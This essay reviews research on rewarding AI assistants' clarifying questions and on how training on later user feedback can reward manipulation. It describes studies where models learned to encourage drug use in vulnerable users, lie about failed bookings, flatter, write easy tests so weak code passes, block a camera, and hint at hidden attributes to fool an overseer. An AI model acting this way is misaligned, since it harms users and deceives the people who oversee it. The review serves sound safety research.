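Anthropic's instructions to Claude favor attempting a task over asking about minor details. The programmer Simon Willison compared the standing instructions, or system prompts, that Anthropic places before each conversation with two versions of Claude. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 had a new section on when to act and when to clarify. It says that people who leave out minor details usually want a reasonable attempt immediately, "not to be interviewed first". Another addition tells Claude not to try to get another message out of a user who is ready to leave.

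Both companies' rules fit the break-even calculation, in which a question is worth more when a wrong guess would do more harm. A user can fix a draft with the wrong tone in one message, and the draft may help them see what they want, but deleted files may be gone for good. However, Laban and colleagues found signs that a premature attempt can make a model's later answers worse, so even a draft that is easy to fix may do some harm.

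The phrase "when appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the model. If the training reward makes asking a safe way to avoid penalties, a sentence in a system prompt may not be enough to counteract that incentive.

### When a question deserves a low score

A reply-level judge can recognise some bad questions. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, has a judge flag repeated questions and questions that the user's instructions already answer. Both faults are visible in the conversation so far. A judge can also mark down a question that the user obviously can't answer, or one whose plausible answers would all lead to the same reply.

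A new and relevant question is harder to judge. *LHAW* also flags an agent that asks at least three questions and gains little from them, but the judge can tell how much the agent gained only after seeing the result. Similarly, when Composer asks about a difficult edit, the judge has to know what Composer did with the answer to tell whether the question was useful or merely postponed the edit.

But a judge who sees the result can be too harsh on a clarifying question. Most people who answer the football question mean soccer, which can make asking seem unnecessary. The question's score should therefore be an average over everyone who might have sent the message, rather than based on one conversation.

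## Rewarding later effects and the incentive to influence users

Averaging a reply's score over many users reduces the effect of chance, but it leaves a more serious problem. If training rewards a reply for what the user later says, chooses or feels, the model can get a higher score either by helping the user or by changing them.

Suppose someone wants help with a cover letter and rates the conversation at the end. Their rating is 5, plus the letter's quality, minus the quality they expected. The assistant has three possible first replies:

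| First reply | Quality of the letter | Quality the user expects | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Asks which achievement matters most for the job | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Warns that most cover letters turn out badly | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The question improves the letter, but training on the final rating favours the warning, which improves nothing. The incentive to give the warning comes from counting later effects, since a judge scoring single replies would have had little reason to reward it. The rating also can't show whether the assistant corrected an unrealistic hope or talked the user out of a reasonable one.

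### Which version of the user should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general theory of this problem. They describe the user by a state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user evaluates events. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. For an interaction of H steps, a developer could add up the rewards in at least three ways:

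- real-time: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), where the user judges each step as they are at that moment;
- initial: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀), where the user as they were at the start judges every step;
- final: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H), where the user as they are at the end judges every step.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer, who rates each at +100. Over three exposures, the ratings he holds at the time of each add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The initial Bob would rate all three at a total of −300, and the final Bob would rate them at +300.

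A satisfaction rating at the end of a conversation resembles the final version, which Carroll and colleagues say gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people. Under this version, converting Bob is worthwhile even if the interaction lasts only one step.

Letting the initial user judge everything also has faults. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, then by this standard the system should keep him believing in them, even if he later has doubts. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves the initial Derek would push him into that life and keep him there.

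A shorter horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Under real-time scoring, converting Bob only breaks even after two steps and yields a net gain from the third, so a short horizon protects him. But clickbait raises reward immediately and reduces trust later, so a short horizon encourages it and a longer one can discourage it. Carroll and colleagues also consider users who have two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that a long enough horizon makes moving the user to the second state optimal under real-time scoring if the average reward per step can be higher there than it ever could be in the first.

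They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the user likes it at least as much as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

Forbidding all influence would also rule out useful pushback. An assistant that explains why antibiotics don't cure colds is trying to change what the user believes, and a tutor is supposed to change the student. The developer therefore has to decide which changes are legitimate, because a reward alone can't determine that.

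### An experiment with users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when some users reward the wrong behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in four settings:

| Setting | Turns | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
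|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | The user making the harmful choice and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

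The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been through safety training. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, learned it too.

Not every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers also varied the share who did. When only 2% of users in the therapy-style setting were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them to take drugs, while giving everyone else proper advice. Average scores can easily miss this, and on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model looked no worse than the original.

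Two countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other countermeasure, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This looks like a clarifying question but is meant to make the user drop the request. A judge that rewards questions for sounding attentive could easily approve of it.

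Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote these faults into them, so the experiment shows what training can do when users' ratings have these faults, but not how common such users are. Two of the four settings had only one turn, so the problem came from letting users supply the reward and didn't require a long horizon. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce much more harm. It is still unclear whether long-horizon training makes manipulation worse in practice.

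### Evidence from real products

Later studies of real users suggest that the incentive exists outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. User ratings can therefore reward the wrong conversations, as they may have done with GPT-4o, although the study doesn't show what training on these ratings would do.

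*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model on one such signal, the "love" reactions that users attached to messages. Messages like "bye, sending love!" had often received this reaction, so the model began to overuse them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the signal and to 2.8% with a heavy one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta on its social chatbots, describes a similar bias and connects it to clarifying questions. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up as they were leaving, when flattery is common, so the model scored flattery highly too.

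The question had contributed to the approval, but the final answer got all the credit. Nie and colleagues decided these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and used them only to help select training examples.

### When the later outcome is the wrong one

A developer can look far ahead and still reward the wrong thing. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made these chatbots more engaging:

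1. They labelled a reply as good if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages, as good if the user didn't ask for a replacement, or as good only if both were true.
2. They trained a reward model to predict these labels.
3. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and sent the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot's own weights didn't change.

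This made conversations up to 70% longer. In a 30-day test, the reward model that combined the two labels raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 30.3% relative to a chatbot without a reward model. A reward model that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations the most, but raised retention by just 12.1%. Conversation length and later retention both measure engagement, but they ranked the reward models differently.

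Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether people were better off. For an entertainment app, returning is at least some evidence that people enjoy it. For a general assistant, the continuation label would often mark a reply that solves the user's problem as bad, because the conversation ends there, and mark a needless question as good, because it keeps the user typing.

An AI can also increase engagement by making it harder for users to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps often send emotionally manipulative messages when users try to say goodbye, and that these messages keep people chatting longer than they intended. The study doesn't show that training on engagement produced the messages, but such training would reward them.

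Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental-health chatbot called Ash, made a more careful attempt. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of users' later behaviour, such as gaining an insight, complaining or returning within a few days. They then used different combinations of these signals to choose among four candidate replies in simulated conversations. The table shows changes compared with choosing at random, in percentage points except for the last column.

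| Signals rewarded | Predicted return | User agrees | User shows distress | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long user messages | −1.08 | −4.60 | +2.40 | +3.21 |
| Agreement only | +1.47 | +8.59 | −2.91 | −2.40 |
| 26 signals | +1.54 | +1.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| All 39 signals | +1.98 | +3.66 | −1.32 | −2.12 |

Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention 95% as much as rewarding the 26 signals did. Signs of distress also fell, but users were writing less, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less distress rather than feeling better. They chose the 26 signals for the released version, although using all 39 gave higher predicted retention.

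In a live test with about 6,700 users per group, the resulting model raised the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 percentage points. Users also expressed more insight and positive emotion, and agreed with the chatbot more. The company did not measure changes in depression symptoms because it considered this impractical at such a scale. It notes that heavier use of Ash is associated with improvement in symptoms, but people who are improving may be more inclined to keep using it. The test is good evidence that combining signals can increase retention without the worst side effects seen in simulation, but weaker evidence that the chatbot treats people better.

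### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

One response is to stop rewarding outcomes. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_immediate(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic because training doesn't credit a step for later rewards, and the approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers later effects when scoring each step. In the cover-letter example, an overseer would see no reason why warning the user should produce a better letter, so the warning would score poorly however much it raised the later rating.

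One of the experiments has the same structure. A model first wrote tests for a program, earning a reward if the tests were correct, and then wrote the program, earning a reward for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so that a poor program would pass. MONA used the same rewards, but the model no longer gained in the second step from making the tests easy in the first. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

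MONA protects only against schemes that need more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the model has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now. Flattery that wins immediate approval therefore remains a problem, as does a reward model with exploitable biases. When Baldo and colleagues scored their counselling assistant reply by reply, it learned to ask several questions in one message, and it kept doing so when training used whole conversations with a simulated patient.

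The larger drawback for clarifying questions is that MONA depends on the kind of judgement that reply-level judges often get wrong. If the overseer undervalues a useful question, the model will learn to guess instead of asking, and success later in the conversation will not correct the overseer's forecast.

Letting the overseer see how the conversation turns out is the obvious remedy, but it can undo the protection. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. When the approval score came from letting a frozen model finish the task, the summariser learned to hint at nationality through a positive or negative tone, because the frozen model responded to the hints and this raised the score.

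Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. An overseer's own prediction is near the safe end, and letting the AI finish the task in a simulator is near the less safe end. CollabLLM's score also belongs near the less safe end because it averages simulated continuations, which allows it to reward hidden schemes as well as useful questions.

A small follow-up shows how much weak forecasts can hurt performance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used a grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can get more reward by blocking the camera that watches the hole. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. It also never cheated with the best learned overseer, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect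 overseer. These were brief pilot runs, so longer training might narrow the gap.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

### What the safeguards do and don't cover

A compromise is to count real rewards for a few steps and forecast the rest. For a clarifying question, counting one further exchange is often enough, and the overseer then only has to judge a finished answer. But the cover-letter warning also raises the reward one exchange later, so any window long enough to credit a clarifying question also rewards lowering the user's expectations. Limiting the window is more useful against slow changes, such as growing dependence on the assistant.

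Measuring success without asking the user addresses the warning directly. If an independent grader scores the letter, the three first replies earn 6, 7 and 6, so the question scores highest. Zhang and colleagues already produce their labels this way, by checking the final answer against a known one. User opinion seems to me the wrong measure here, because a program that fails its tests has failed even if its user is pleased with it.

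Even with an independent measure, an assistant can raise its score by steering the user towards an easier goal. An assistant writing a program could ask, "Do you really need it to handle missing files?" If the user says no, the program becomes easier to write. Scoring the result against the user's original goal removes that incentive, but it also penalises an assistant that helps the user discover they want something else.

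Measuring task success can also miss dishonesty. When a booking fails, the user has no ticket whether the assistant admits the failure or lies about it, so a score based on completed bookings is the same either way. The developer also has to check the assistant's claims against the booking system's records.

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes separately from the conversation, which keeps the assistant's claims from inflating the predicted result. This works well against false claims about a television, but less well when the assistant lowers the user's standards. A job applicant who has been led to expect no reply may be delighted with a polite rejection, even if the simulator predicted the rejection correctly. Farquhar and colleagues also consider feedback based on outcomes riskier for future systems than feedback based on forecasts, because it can reward multi-step schemes.

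For coding, factual questions and other work with a checkable result, an independent measure is the best of these options, and clarifying questions still get credit for what they achieve. Emotional support and personal advice are harder because much of the benefit lies in how the user thinks and feels. In those cases, an overseer's forecast offers some protection against multi-step manipulation, but it may undervalue questions and pushback.

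The experiments leave much between these two cases untested. The MONA experiments didn't involve conversations with users, and Williams and colleagues didn't test whether assistants still ask useful clarifying questions under their countermeasures. CollabLLM's user study measured ratings and time, but not whether the assistant changed what users expected or wanted. A direct test would be to train three copies of one assistant, one on users' final ratings, one on independently measured success and one on overseers' forecasts, then record real users' goals and expectations before and after they talk to each copy.
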